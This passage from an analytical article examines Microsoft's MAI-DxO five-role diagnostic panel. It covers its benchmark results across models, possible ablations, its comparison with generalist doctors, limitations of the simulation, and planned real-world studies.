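Begeek reports that on the emergency admissions, the panel made almost no difference to GPT-5's accuracy or cost, and that GPT-5.5's gain disappeared too. Perhaps ordinary illnesses give Dr. Challenger little to argue against, and a short work-up leaves Dr. Stewardship few tests to cut. The developers built the original panel on journal cases, so it may also be especially suited to them. If the emergency cases are easy, a hospital could use the panel only for patients who puzzle their doctors, but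 if the prompts fit only one kind of case, Microsoft would have to rewrite them.

### The earlier results on o3 and other models

In the 2025 preprint, the panel made a strong model slightly more accurate and spent much less. With o3, it solved 249 cases, compared with 239 for o3 alone, and spent $3,115 less on each. Nori and colleagues report that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. The weaker models gained most, so the average is a poor guide to what a hospital using the best available model could expect.

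To find out which gains could be luck, the researchers used a paired permutation test. The software goes through the cases, randomly swapping the plain model's mark with the panel's in some of them, and then recalculates the gain. It does this 10,000 times. If the shuffled marks rarely produce a gain as large as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The gains in accuracy from the panel were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's two reasoning models in the study. For both of those, the cost per case fell significantly.

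The panel got ten more cases right than o3 alone. The statistical significance of that gain depends on how many cases the two disagreed about, which the preprint doesn't report. Suppose they disagreed on 40, with the panel right on 25 and o3 alone right on 15. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives 25 or more heads about 8% of the time, so luck would be a reasonable explanation. If they disagreed on only 20 and the panel was right on 15, the chance would be about 2%.

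The panel may have had an effect even though the result isn't significant. GPT-5 later gained a similar number of cases, 13, which makes a small real benefit more believable for strong models. But the second result doesn't independently confirm the first, because both appear to come from the same 304 cases. If some peculiarity of those cases favoured the panel in 2025, it probably did so again in 2026.

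### What the hand sanitizer case can prove

In the hand sanitizer case that Nori and colleagues describe, plain o3 spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis, while MAI-DxO reached the right one for $795. Both versions' hypotheses involved something toxic. Plain o3's was antibiotic poisoning, which gave it some reason to order a brain MRI and EEG, because certain antibiotics can cause confusion and abnormal brain activity.

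The panel considered a wider range of poisons and asked about sanitizer first, so it could go straight to a test for toxic alcohols. The raised acetone fitted what the patient had admitted, since many sanitizers contain isopropyl alcohol, which the body turns into acetone.

The panel succeeded in this case where the plain model failed, but that doesn't show that the roles were the reason. Language models generate text partly at random, so plain o3 might have asked about sanitizer on a second attempt, and the panel might not have. Running each version 20 times on this patient would show how much of the difference was luck. If the panel asked the question 18 times and the plain model twice, the case would be much stronger evidence for the panel.

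The researchers also describe no case in which the panel was wrong and the model alone was right. The invented example of 40 disagreements would include 15 such cases. In some, Dr. Challenger might have talked the panel out of a correct diagnosis, or Dr. Stewardship might have rejected the scan that would have settled it. Readers would learn more about the design from those cases than from another success.

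### Why the panel might do better

The simplest explanation for the savings is that the panel was told to save money. Dr. Stewardship's only job is to look for cheaper tests, while the baseline prompt asks for "enough questions and tests" and doesn't mention price. Adding a sentence to the baseline prompt saying that each test costs money and that unnecessary tests count against the model might achieve a good part of the same savings.

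The panel's limit of three tests per round could also save money. Nori and colleagues let the baseline make several requests at once too, but its prompt sets no limit, so it could order a dozen tests before seeing any results. Restricting the panel further, to one request at a time, cut its costs by about a fifth. Going from no limit to three might therefore save at least as much, and such a limit doesn't require a panel of virtual doctors.

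The panel's longer, more careful instructions may matter more for accuracy than its personas do. A prompt could ask one ordinary assistant to keep a list of three diseases, look for evidence against the first, choose tests that distinguish between them and check the order for mistakes. That prompt would contain most of the same medical advice without the personas. Models seem to need some of this advice. HealthDay reported that they are weak at differential diagnosis, so an instruction to write the list down could help with or without personas.

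The gain may also come from extra computation. Having to produce objections and a cost review may make a model reason for longer before it acts, which often helps reasoning models on hard problems. This applies most clearly to the ensemble, which makes several attempts at each case. On o3, the ensemble solved 21 more cases than one run of the plain model, a significant gain, but the preprint has no result for several plain runs with a final vote.

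The roles themselves may also explain some of the gain. A model writing as Dr. Challenger may raise objections that it wouldn't raise if it were just given a list of instructions to be critical. The panel's design depends on this explanation, which is the hardest to isolate because the panel changes everything else at the same time.

### Removing one part at a time

Researchers separate such explanations by ablation, which means removing one part of a system, running it again and seeing what gets worse. They can also add a single part to the baseline. For MAI-DxO, the most useful runs would be these:

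| Version to run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt plus a sentence about cost | How much of the saving comes from mentioning money |
| Plain prompt plus a limit of three tests per turn | How much of the saving comes from smaller orders |
| The panel's instructions with no doctor personas | Whether the roles matter beyond the advice they contain |
| Several plain runs with a final choice, matched to the ensemble's computing | Whether more attempts would do as well as more panels |
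| The panel without Dr. Challenger | Whether arguing against the leading diagnosis improves accuracy |

Neither paper is known to have tested the panel with a role left out. The only experiment that the preprint calls an ablation compares single and batched requests. Its budgeted configuration shows the effect of giving the panel a cost tracker and a spending limit, but all five doctors are present with or without them. Press reports on the *Science* paper give results with and without the whole panel but mention no run that leaves out a role.

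Removing parts one by one can also mislead when two parts serve the same purpose. Dr. Challenger and the message asking whether the system is sure of its diagnosis both guard against stopping too soon. If the researchers removed either one, the other might make up for it, and they could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. To avoid this, they would have to test combinations, and five roles that can each be on or off make 32 versions.

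Running all 32 versions on 304 cases would cost around $1,500, at o3's rate of about 15 cents of computing per case. The models that play the Gatekeeper and the Judge might add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny for a company of Microsoft's size.

The shortage of cases is a more serious obstacle. If removing one doctor changed the verdict on 10% of cases and lowered overall accuracy by 2 points, researchers would need about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual standard of significance. The NEJM cases and the emergency admissions total 629. With these, researchers could probably tell whether the whole set of personas is worth having, or whether a sentence about cost accounts for most of the savings, but they couldn't rank the five doctors by usefulness.

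Anyone with a licence for the journal cases could add the sentence about cost to the plain baseline agent's prompt and rerun it, because Nori and colleagues have put the prompt and code on the project website. Only Microsoft, or someone else with its panel prompts, can test the original panel with parts removed.

### How much credit belongs to the underlying model

Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, argues that the system's performance comes largely from the underlying model and much less from the orchestration. Begeek takes a similar view. The summary of Kantrowitz's interview with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in *Inside Microsoft’s AI That Diagnoses Better Than Doctors* gives the opposite view: "Orchestration is the secret weapon."

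Yesil is right in the sense that the panel's five roles can't diagnose anyone without a model. A more useful test is to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of adding the panel. With the plain prompt, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 raises accuracy by 32.5 points. Adding the panel raises it by about 22 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 4 for GPT-5, so on these numbers the choice of model matters more.

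It is fair to say that the underlying model accounts for most of the accuracy with GPT-5 and o3, but this isn't a general rule. Plain GPT-5.5 was less accurate than plain GPT-5, and adding the panel more than made up the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel also came within about 3 points of plain GPT-5.5.

In the preprint, Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel added little accuracy to OpenAI's reasoning models because those models were already doing well, and they emphasise the savings instead. Their cost argument holds up against the baseline they chose. On o3, the budgeted panel was slightly more accurate than the plain model at less than a third of the price.

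Their explanation for the small gains in accuracy is less convincing now. If a high starting score were the main limit, the panel should correct roughly the same share of each model's mistakes. It corrected about 15% of o3's, 20% of GPT-5's, 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and around half of GPT-5.5's. How each model responds to the two prompts must also matter.

Microsoft's other reply is that the panel works across models, so a hospital doesn't need to "version chase", or rebuild its system for each new release. The results on GPT-5.5 support this better than anything in the preprint, because changing the model hurt the plain prompt's performance but not the panel's. Even if the panel adds only a few points to the current best model's score, steady performance across models would have some value to a hospital.

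A model can also learn to investigate step by step without a panel. In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, on medical texts and then on about 10,000 worked examples. In the last stage, they had it try several next steps at each point in a case and rewarded those that led to correct answers. When two routes were equally correct, they gave a higher reward to the one that required less work from human doctors. This trained a rough counterpart to Dr. Stewardship into the model.

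On test data that included 344 NEJM cases, the trained model was more accurate at stepwise diagnosis than GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 100 times as many weights. Those three models are now old, and Xu and colleagues did not compare their model with MAI-DxO. But their result suggests that a single model can learn to choose the next question well, and that a five-member panel is one of several ways to bring out that skill.

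### What other research on panels has found

One model plays every role in MAI-DxO, so comparing the panel with the model alone compares two ways of prompting the same model. MAI-DxO is therefore a poor example of several models outperforming one, though doctors writing about it have sometimes taken it as evidence for teams of AI agents in general. In *AI vs doctors*, a commentary on the BMJ's website, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) write that systems of this kind outperform single models and give answers that are easier to interpret.

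*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025), which the preprint cites, provides better evidence on dividing up medical work. The study used 2,400 hospital cases of four abdominal conditions, including appendicitis and pancreatitis, and split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the disease. Systems with a separate agent for each step generally did better than a single agent. But a system that combined the best-performing model for each step was only 67.7% accurate, against 77.4% for a leading multi-agent system whose parts performed less well separately.

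Combining better components produced a worse system, apparently because they passed information to each other less well. For MAI-DxO, this means that testing Dr. Test-Chooser alone could be misleading, since well-chosen tests are little use if Dr. Hypothesis misreads the results. This is also a reason to run ablations on the whole panel instead of grading each doctor separately.

Other results are less favourable to teams of agents. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) compared groups of agents with single models and conventional software in *MedAgentBoard*, a benchmark of medical tasks. The groups helped with some tasks, such as completing all the steps of a clinical workflow, but did not consistently beat a strong single model at answering medical questions. Answering a question from a finished text is quite different from investigating a patient, as SDBench requires, so the panel could still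 provide a real benefit there.

Debate may contribute less than it appears to. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of agents arguing with each other from the effect of taking a majority vote among several answers. Across seven benchmarks, only one of them medical, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement usually attributed to debate. The finding doesn't apply directly to a single MAI-DxO panel, because its five doctors don't vote. It is more relevant to the ensemble, where making several attempts at a case might help more than the arguments within each attempt.

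Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested many personas in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* and found that telling a model who it was did not generally improve its answers to factual questions. A persona's name alone probably does little for MAI-DxO either. But Dr. Challenger's prompt also gives the model a task, which could help even if the name doesn't.

Outside programmers have tried to rebuild the panel. One open-source version, Open-MAI-Dx-Orchestrator, comes from The Swarm Corporation, which makes software for groups of AI agents. Microsoft had published short definitions of the roles but not the full prompts, so Swarm's programmers had to write their own. A poor score on SDBench could therefore be due to their wording, while a good score would support the general idea of a panel without confirming Microsoft's figures. A proper replication would need the original prompts,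 the licensed cases and a baseline that accounts for the cost of tests.

Models newer than GPT-5.5 are already in use. 新智元's *全球办公AI王座易主！GPT-5.6接管微软全家桶，数亿打工人集体换脑* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 had become the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs. The panel might add 4 points to such a model's score, or 15, or nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 responded to the panel so differently that a model's score without it is a poor guide to how much it will add. Someone would have to test the newer model with and without the panel to find out.

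## How it compared with doctors, and what the comparison leaves out

The doctors Microsoft compared with MAI-DxO were generalists, who treat a wide range of illnesses. Сизов describes them as primary care doctors and general internists who each worked alone. They began with the same short summaries as the system, sent their questions and test orders to the same Gatekeeper, and had one attempt at the diagnosis. The Judge marked their answers by the same scheme.

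The *Science* paper gives separate results on the NEJM cases for closed-book doctors, who relied on memory, and open-book doctors, who could use textbooks and the internet.

| Diagnostician | NEJM cases | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Open-book doctors | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| Closed-book doctors | 22.3% | – |

*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the paper's abstract, which pairs the 46.8% with the open-book score, so the doctors who worked on the emergency cases probably had reference works too. The headline's "4 times" fits only the comparison with the closed-book doctors. MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as the open-book doctors.

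The 2025 preprint had only a closed-book comparison. The Stack reported that the 21 American and British doctors in it had an average accuracy of 19.9%. The newer closed-book score is similar, so the poor result in 2025 was probably not due to which doctors took part, unless many of the same people are in both groups.

Access to references raised doctors' scores by about 14 percentage points, less than a quarter of the gap between the closed-book doctors and MAI-DxO. A reference work helps most when a doctor already has a disease in mind. In the scurvy case, for example, a doctor who suspected nerve damage could read about it at length without coming across vitamin C. The open-book score may be slightly too high if any search happened to turn up the published answer.

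### Twenty-five questions before the first test

The doctors in the *Science* paper asked an average of 5.6 questions before ordering their first test, while MAI-DxO asked 25.5. If the preprint's limit of five questions per round applied, the system would have gone through at least five rounds, on average, before ordering a test.

The researchers think the longer history helps most with rare exposures and with infections patients catch while travelling. These illnesses can look just like common ones until the patient mentions something they did. Fever and cloudy patches on the lungs suggest ordinary pneumonia, but a patient who has just swept out a barn full of mouse droppings may have hantavirus.

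Suppose there are 60 questions worth asking a patient with a fever, and only one would bring out the important fact. Someone choosing at random would ask it about 9% of the time with 5.6 questions and a little over 40% of the time with 25.5. Doctors don't choose at random, and a good doctor's first five questions are much more useful than the next 20. But a short, sensible history is most likely to miss unusual exposures.

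The extra questions may not be the main reason for the extra accuracy. A diagnostician who knows about hantavirus is more likely to think of it and ask about mice, so a good question can be a sign of medical knowledge. To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of that knowledge, researchers could limit MAI-DxO to six questions, or give the doctors a list of 25 standard questions to work through before they order tests. If the doctors' scores then rose by 20 points, doctors could get a good part of the system's benefit from a printed list.

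The doctors also had less reason to keep asking questions, since in the preprint they typed them one at a time, while the system could send five at once. Extra questions within a visit were free, so only the effort of typing discouraged the doctors from taking a very long medical history.

### Generalists working alone

Сизов points out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle patients as puzzling as those in the NEJM cases, but neither took part in the comparison. A family doctor who suspects a rare disease will often refer the patient instead of trying to name it. That may be the best decision available, but SDBench gives no credit for a referral. A doctor who recognised that the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease needed a hospital specialist, but couldn't diagnose her, would get the same mark as one who missed the danger.

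King and Nori reply in the 2025 announcement that no single physician can cover the full range of the journal's cases, so a system that does offers something new. King has since made a more practical argument. He told TechCrunch, as Сизов reports, that the biggest problem in providing medical care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and supply. For someone who has to wait six months to see a specialist, a generalist is the realistic alternative.

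These are good reasons to compare MAI-DxO with generalists, and the results show that it recognises rare diseases far more often than a generalist working alone. But they don't show that it would do better than a large hospital, where the generalist can call a colleague.

A fair test against specialists would be hard to design, because the choice of specialist gives away part of the answer. A haematologist who was given a case would reasonably suspect a blood disease. The researchers could instead let a generalist consult any specialist during the case and add the fee to the bill. This would be closer to hospital practice and would also test whether the generalist knew whom to ask.

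A team of generalists might also do much better than one. If five open-book doctors each had an independent 36.1% chance of solving a case, and the group always recognised the right answer when one of them suggested it, the group would solve

1 − (1 − 0.361)⁵ ≈ 0.89

or 89% of the cases. Real doctors would fall well short of this, since the cases that defeat one tend to defeat the others and groups sometimes reject a correct suggestion. The calculation gives only an upper limit, but MAI-DxO's 83.2% is below it, so the published results can't rule out that a good team would match the system.

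The emergency admissions are a better test of generalists because they include common conditions, but the doctors still got fewer than half of them right. The hospital's doctors had made these diagnoses during ordinary care, so a competent generalist should have been able to diagnose many of the cases. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the format. The doctors being tested were typing to a program, with no patient in front of them and nobody's health at stake, and they had to name the condition precisely enough for the Judge to mark it correct.

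MAI-DxO and the doctors used the same text exchange and the same marking scheme, which rules out the most obvious kinds of unfairness. But the format may still have put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they learn their work by talking to people and examining them, while a language model works only in text.

### Whether the choice of cases favoured the system

The doctors worked on the 56 most recent NEJM cases, while the 83.2% covers all 304. For the 2025 version, the two can be compared on the same 56 cases. MAI-DxO running on o3 solved 47 (83.9%), while the doctors averaged 19.9%, so the mismatch in cases did not exaggerate the system's lead then. The *Science* abstract has no separate figure for GPT-5 on those 56 cases.

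A rough calculation suggests that the mismatch can't explain the newer result either. If the 56 cases were a random sample of the 304, MAI-DxO's score on them would normally be within about 9 points of 83.2%. The open-book doctors' 36.1% is uncertain by roughly 13 points because there were so few cases. Even if both errors favoured the system by the full margin, it would still lead by about 74% to 49%. The 56 cases are the latest ones, not a random sample, but nothing in the preprint suggests that recent cases were harder for the AI systems.

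Memorization is a more serious worry, because GPT-5 may have read some of the published cases during training. One can work out how much it would have had to remember to create the whole lead. Suppose that the system recognised a share m of the cases and solved all of those, and that on the rest it was no better than an open-book doctor. Then

m + (1 − m) × 0.361 = 0.832

which gives m ≈ 0.74. It would have had to recognise about three-quarters of the cases. That seems very unlikely, partly because GPT-5.5, a newer model with more chance to have seen them, scored lower than GPT-5 when both worked without the panel. A smaller amount of memorization is quite possible but would matter less. If the system had memorized a fifth of the cases, its accuracy on the others would still be 79%.

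The same calculation gives a share of 63% for the emergency admissions. Access to those records is restricted, so memorization on that scale is even harder to believe.

### Patients who were all ill

The *Science* abstract describes the hospital cases as "emergency department–to–admission encounters", so every patient was ill enough to be admitted. The cases leave out the many people whom an emergency department examines, reassures and sends home. Adding the hospital cases partly addresses the objection that the preprint tested only rare diseases, but they can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious illness in someone who doesn't have one.

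This false-positive rate would matter a lot in a waiting room. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have a dangerous condition and the system identifies 18 of them. The table shows what would happen at two possible false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Ill people it flags | Well people it flags | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | About 20 | 48% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

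At the higher rate, five out of six alarms would be false, and staff would soon start ignoring them. SDBench couldn't distinguish these two systems, because it includes no healthy people like these 980.

The benchmark also rewards persistence, because every case has a disease to find and "nothing serious" is never the right diagnosis. In family practice, the hard decision is often to stop looking and ask the patient to come back in two weeks.

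### Findings already put into words

MAI-DxO works from text. It has to ask for findings, but it doesn't have to see or hear them itself. If the case file mentions a heart murmur, a doctor has already heard it through a stethoscope. If a scan report describes thickened tissue around a kidney, a radiologist has already found it.

The doctors in the comparison also worked from text, so they couldn't use their skill at observing patients, which the system never had. In person, a doctor can notice that a patient is grey and sweating, or that a husband keeps answering for his wife. Someone reading typed replies learns these details only if they are in the file and the reader thinks to ask.

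Hospital staff could supply the information that MAI-DxO can't gather itself. Radiologists already write reports on scans, and a nurse or doctor could examine the patient and type in the findings. This works well for scans but less well for physical examination, because people find more when they know what they are looking for, and MAI-DxO would depend on someone else's thoroughness.

### What the researchers and other doctors conclude

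The *Science* abstract makes the fairly modest claim that the findings, from "a controlled benchmark setting", "highlight the promise of language models for supporting more accurate, lower-cost diagnoses". Supporting a diagnosis is a much smaller role than making one alone, and the abstract does not claim that patients would live longer or recover sooner. EconoTimes adds that the simulations did not establish how well patients would be treated, and that the estimated costs are not savings any hospital has made.

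Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who specialises in clinical biochemistry and was not part of the study, makes the same distinction more bluntly, writing that "diagnostic accuracy is not patient outcome." A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it comes in time and changes what the doctors do. In some of the journal's cases, two candidate diseases might call for the same steroid treatment, so choosing correctly between them would raise the score without helping the patient. In other cases, a correct diagnosis a day earlier could save a life, but the accuracy score counts both kinds of case equally.

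Yesil also objects that simulated files lack the noise and missing data of real hospital work. His point about missing data holds, because a diagnostician in the simulation never has to manage without a result, whereas a hospital laboratory can lose samples and a patient's old records may be in another city. He also calls the cases static, which is not quite right, since SDBench releases its findings step by step.

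*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, extends this caution to the whole field. Its supplement compares doctors with AI systems across recent studies and finds that the best models match or beat doctors on selected diagnosis and treatment-planning tasks. But most of the studies used simulated patients or tidy written cases, and the supplement concludes that the studies don't establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care.

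### When a patient replaces the Gatekeeper

A system that expects answers as reliable as the Gatekeeper's will read too much into a real patient's "no".

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fungal infection that people catch in caves. Of those who have it, 90% have been in a cave recently, compared with 10% of similar patients without it. If the patient denies having been in a cave recently and the answer is reliable, the chance of infection falls to about 1.2%. Now suppose that three in ten people who have been in a cave forget the trip or don't think it counts. The chance of hearing "no" is then 37% for an infected patient and 93% for an uninfected one, so the chance of infection falls only to about 4.2%. A system that treated the answer as reliable would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three, and might drop the disease from its list of three.

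Experienced doctors deal with this by asking again in different words or asking a relative. MAI-DxO could probably learn to do the same, but doing so wouldn't help it on SDBench, because the second answer would match the first.

At 20 seconds for each question and answer, asking 25 questions would also take more than eight minutes, and longer if the questions bundle several symptoms together, as some did in the preprint's transcript. Few emergency doctors can spare that for every patient. A computer can ask while the patient is waiting anyway, which may be the system's most practical advantage. But the patients who most need attention often can't get through 25 questions on a tablet, for example because they are confused or struggling to breathe.

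In the simulation, a biopsy result arrives as soon as the panel orders the biopsy, and the patient's condition doesn't change in the meantime. Doctors often have to start treatment before they know the diagnosis. If they suspect bacterial meningitis, they start antibiotics without waiting for the laboratory to grow the bacteria, because the delay could kill the patient. SDBench doesn't score that decision. It also leaves out what doctors learn by waiting, such as whether a fever goes away by itself.

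Tests can also cause harm. A needle in the abdomen occasionally causes serious bleeding, and scans often show harmless lumps that lead to more scans and sometimes to surgery. The Gatekeeper has to keep its invented results consistent with the case, so it seems unlikely to add a lump unrelated to the diagnosis. A system that orders tests freely would therefore probably look safer in the simulation than in a hospital.

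Finally, a clinician would have to check the advice, and neither paper is known to have tested doctors working together with MAI-DxO. Checking doesn't automatically help. Take the 80.3% accuracy on emergency admissions, and suppose a doctor accepts 95% of the system's correct diagnoses and puts right 30% of its mistakes. Together they would be correct in

0.803 × 0.95 + 0.197 × 0.30 ≈ 0.82

or 82% of cases. If the doctor accepted only 90% of the correct diagnoses, the result would be 78%, slightly worse than the system alone. Both are far better than the 46.8% that doctors managed by themselves, but the example shows how much depends on whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad. A doctor who accepted everything would add nothing, and one in five patients would have a wrong diagnosis with a doctor's signature on it.

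Some doctors already use general AI models for diagnosis. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, cites a 2024 survey in which 12% of physicians reported using AI as a diagnostic tool. It also warns that few studies have examined language models in real clinical care.

### Other AI systems with real records and real patients

Brodeur and colleagues published one of those few studies in *Science* on 30 April 2026. They tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the health records and the limited information available at the time. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more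 accurately than physicians* that, early in an emergency visit, the model named the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for the physicians.

The model's lead of 12 to 17 points is about half as large as MAI-DxO's lead of 33.5 points on the emergency admissions, even though both sets of records come from the same hospital. The models and the marking differed, so the difference could have several causes. But Brodeur's physicians read notes, as they ordinarily do at work, and didn't have to draw out each finding through a chat window. This fits the suspicion that SDBench's format lowered its doctors' scores. The AI still won when the doctors had a more familiar task, though, which suggests that the format doesn't fully explain MAI-DxO's lead.

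Adam Rodman, a clinical researcher at Beth Israel who co-wrote the study, told the broadcaster, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." That is true of real records, but Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* notes that the model worked from written documentation alone. A nurse or doctor had already spoken to the patient, decided what mattered and written it down. MAI-DxO has gathered information for itself, but only from a simulated patient.

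Google's AMIE, a conversational system for medical history-taking and diagnosis, has gone further than MAI-DxO by talking to real patients. On 9 October 2026, Beth Israel announced the results of a feasibility study, according to 字母榜. Ninety-eight patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat at home and then came in for an outpatient visit, where the doctor could read the conversation or a summary of it beforehand. A physician supervised every chat as it happened. The study shows that patients will answer an AI system's questions before an appointment, but it was too small and too closely supervised to show how often AMIE would make a dangerous mistake on its own.

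### The planned study at Beth Israel and the project with Mayo Clinic

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Reuters reports that the study will be in emergency department waiting rooms and will test triage, the decision about which patients need attention first.

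Microsoft's announcement gave no start date for the study, but King told The Verge in October that it could begin "within the next couple of months". The partners had published no clinical results when 字母榜 wrote about the plan on 28 October.

Triage is a different task from the diagnosis that SDBench tests. A triage nurse doesn't need to know whether a patient with chest pain has a torn aorta or a heart attack, only that the patient can't wait. A system could be excellent at rare diagnoses and still rank a waiting room badly, for instance by putting people with rare but slow-moving illnesses ahead of someone with a common, urgent one. MAI-DxO's accuracy on the NEJM cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it will triage patients.

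The study should fill some of the gaps in the simulation. Its patients will give their own vague or mistaken answers. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious, so the researchers could measure how often the system raises a false alarm. The system's skill at asking questions should also be useful, since the patients have time and nobody has taken their history yet.

Keeping the physicians' evaluations independent is a sensible precaution at this stage, because a mistake by the system shouldn't affect anyone's care. But it also means the study can't show whether the system improves care. That would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to triage with or without the system's advice. If ordinary triage overlooked a dangerous condition in 3% of patients and the system reduced that to 2%, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting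 the difference.

A good result also wouldn't show how well the system works at other hospitals. The emergency records in the *Science* paper, Brodeur's cases and the AMIE patients all come from Beth Israel, a teaching hospital. Results might differ at a rural hospital with other kinds of patients and shorter notes.

Yesil names Mayo Clinic as a second site for real-world trials, but Microsoft describes its work there as a separate project. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, the two organisations are developing a healthcare model that will draw on Mayo's clinical data and expertise. Microsoft presents the project as building on MAI-DxO, which may explain the confusion. But the project is meant to produce a new underlying model, so good results there would be evidence for that model and little evidence about the five-doctor panel, unless the clinic also ran the panel on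 it.
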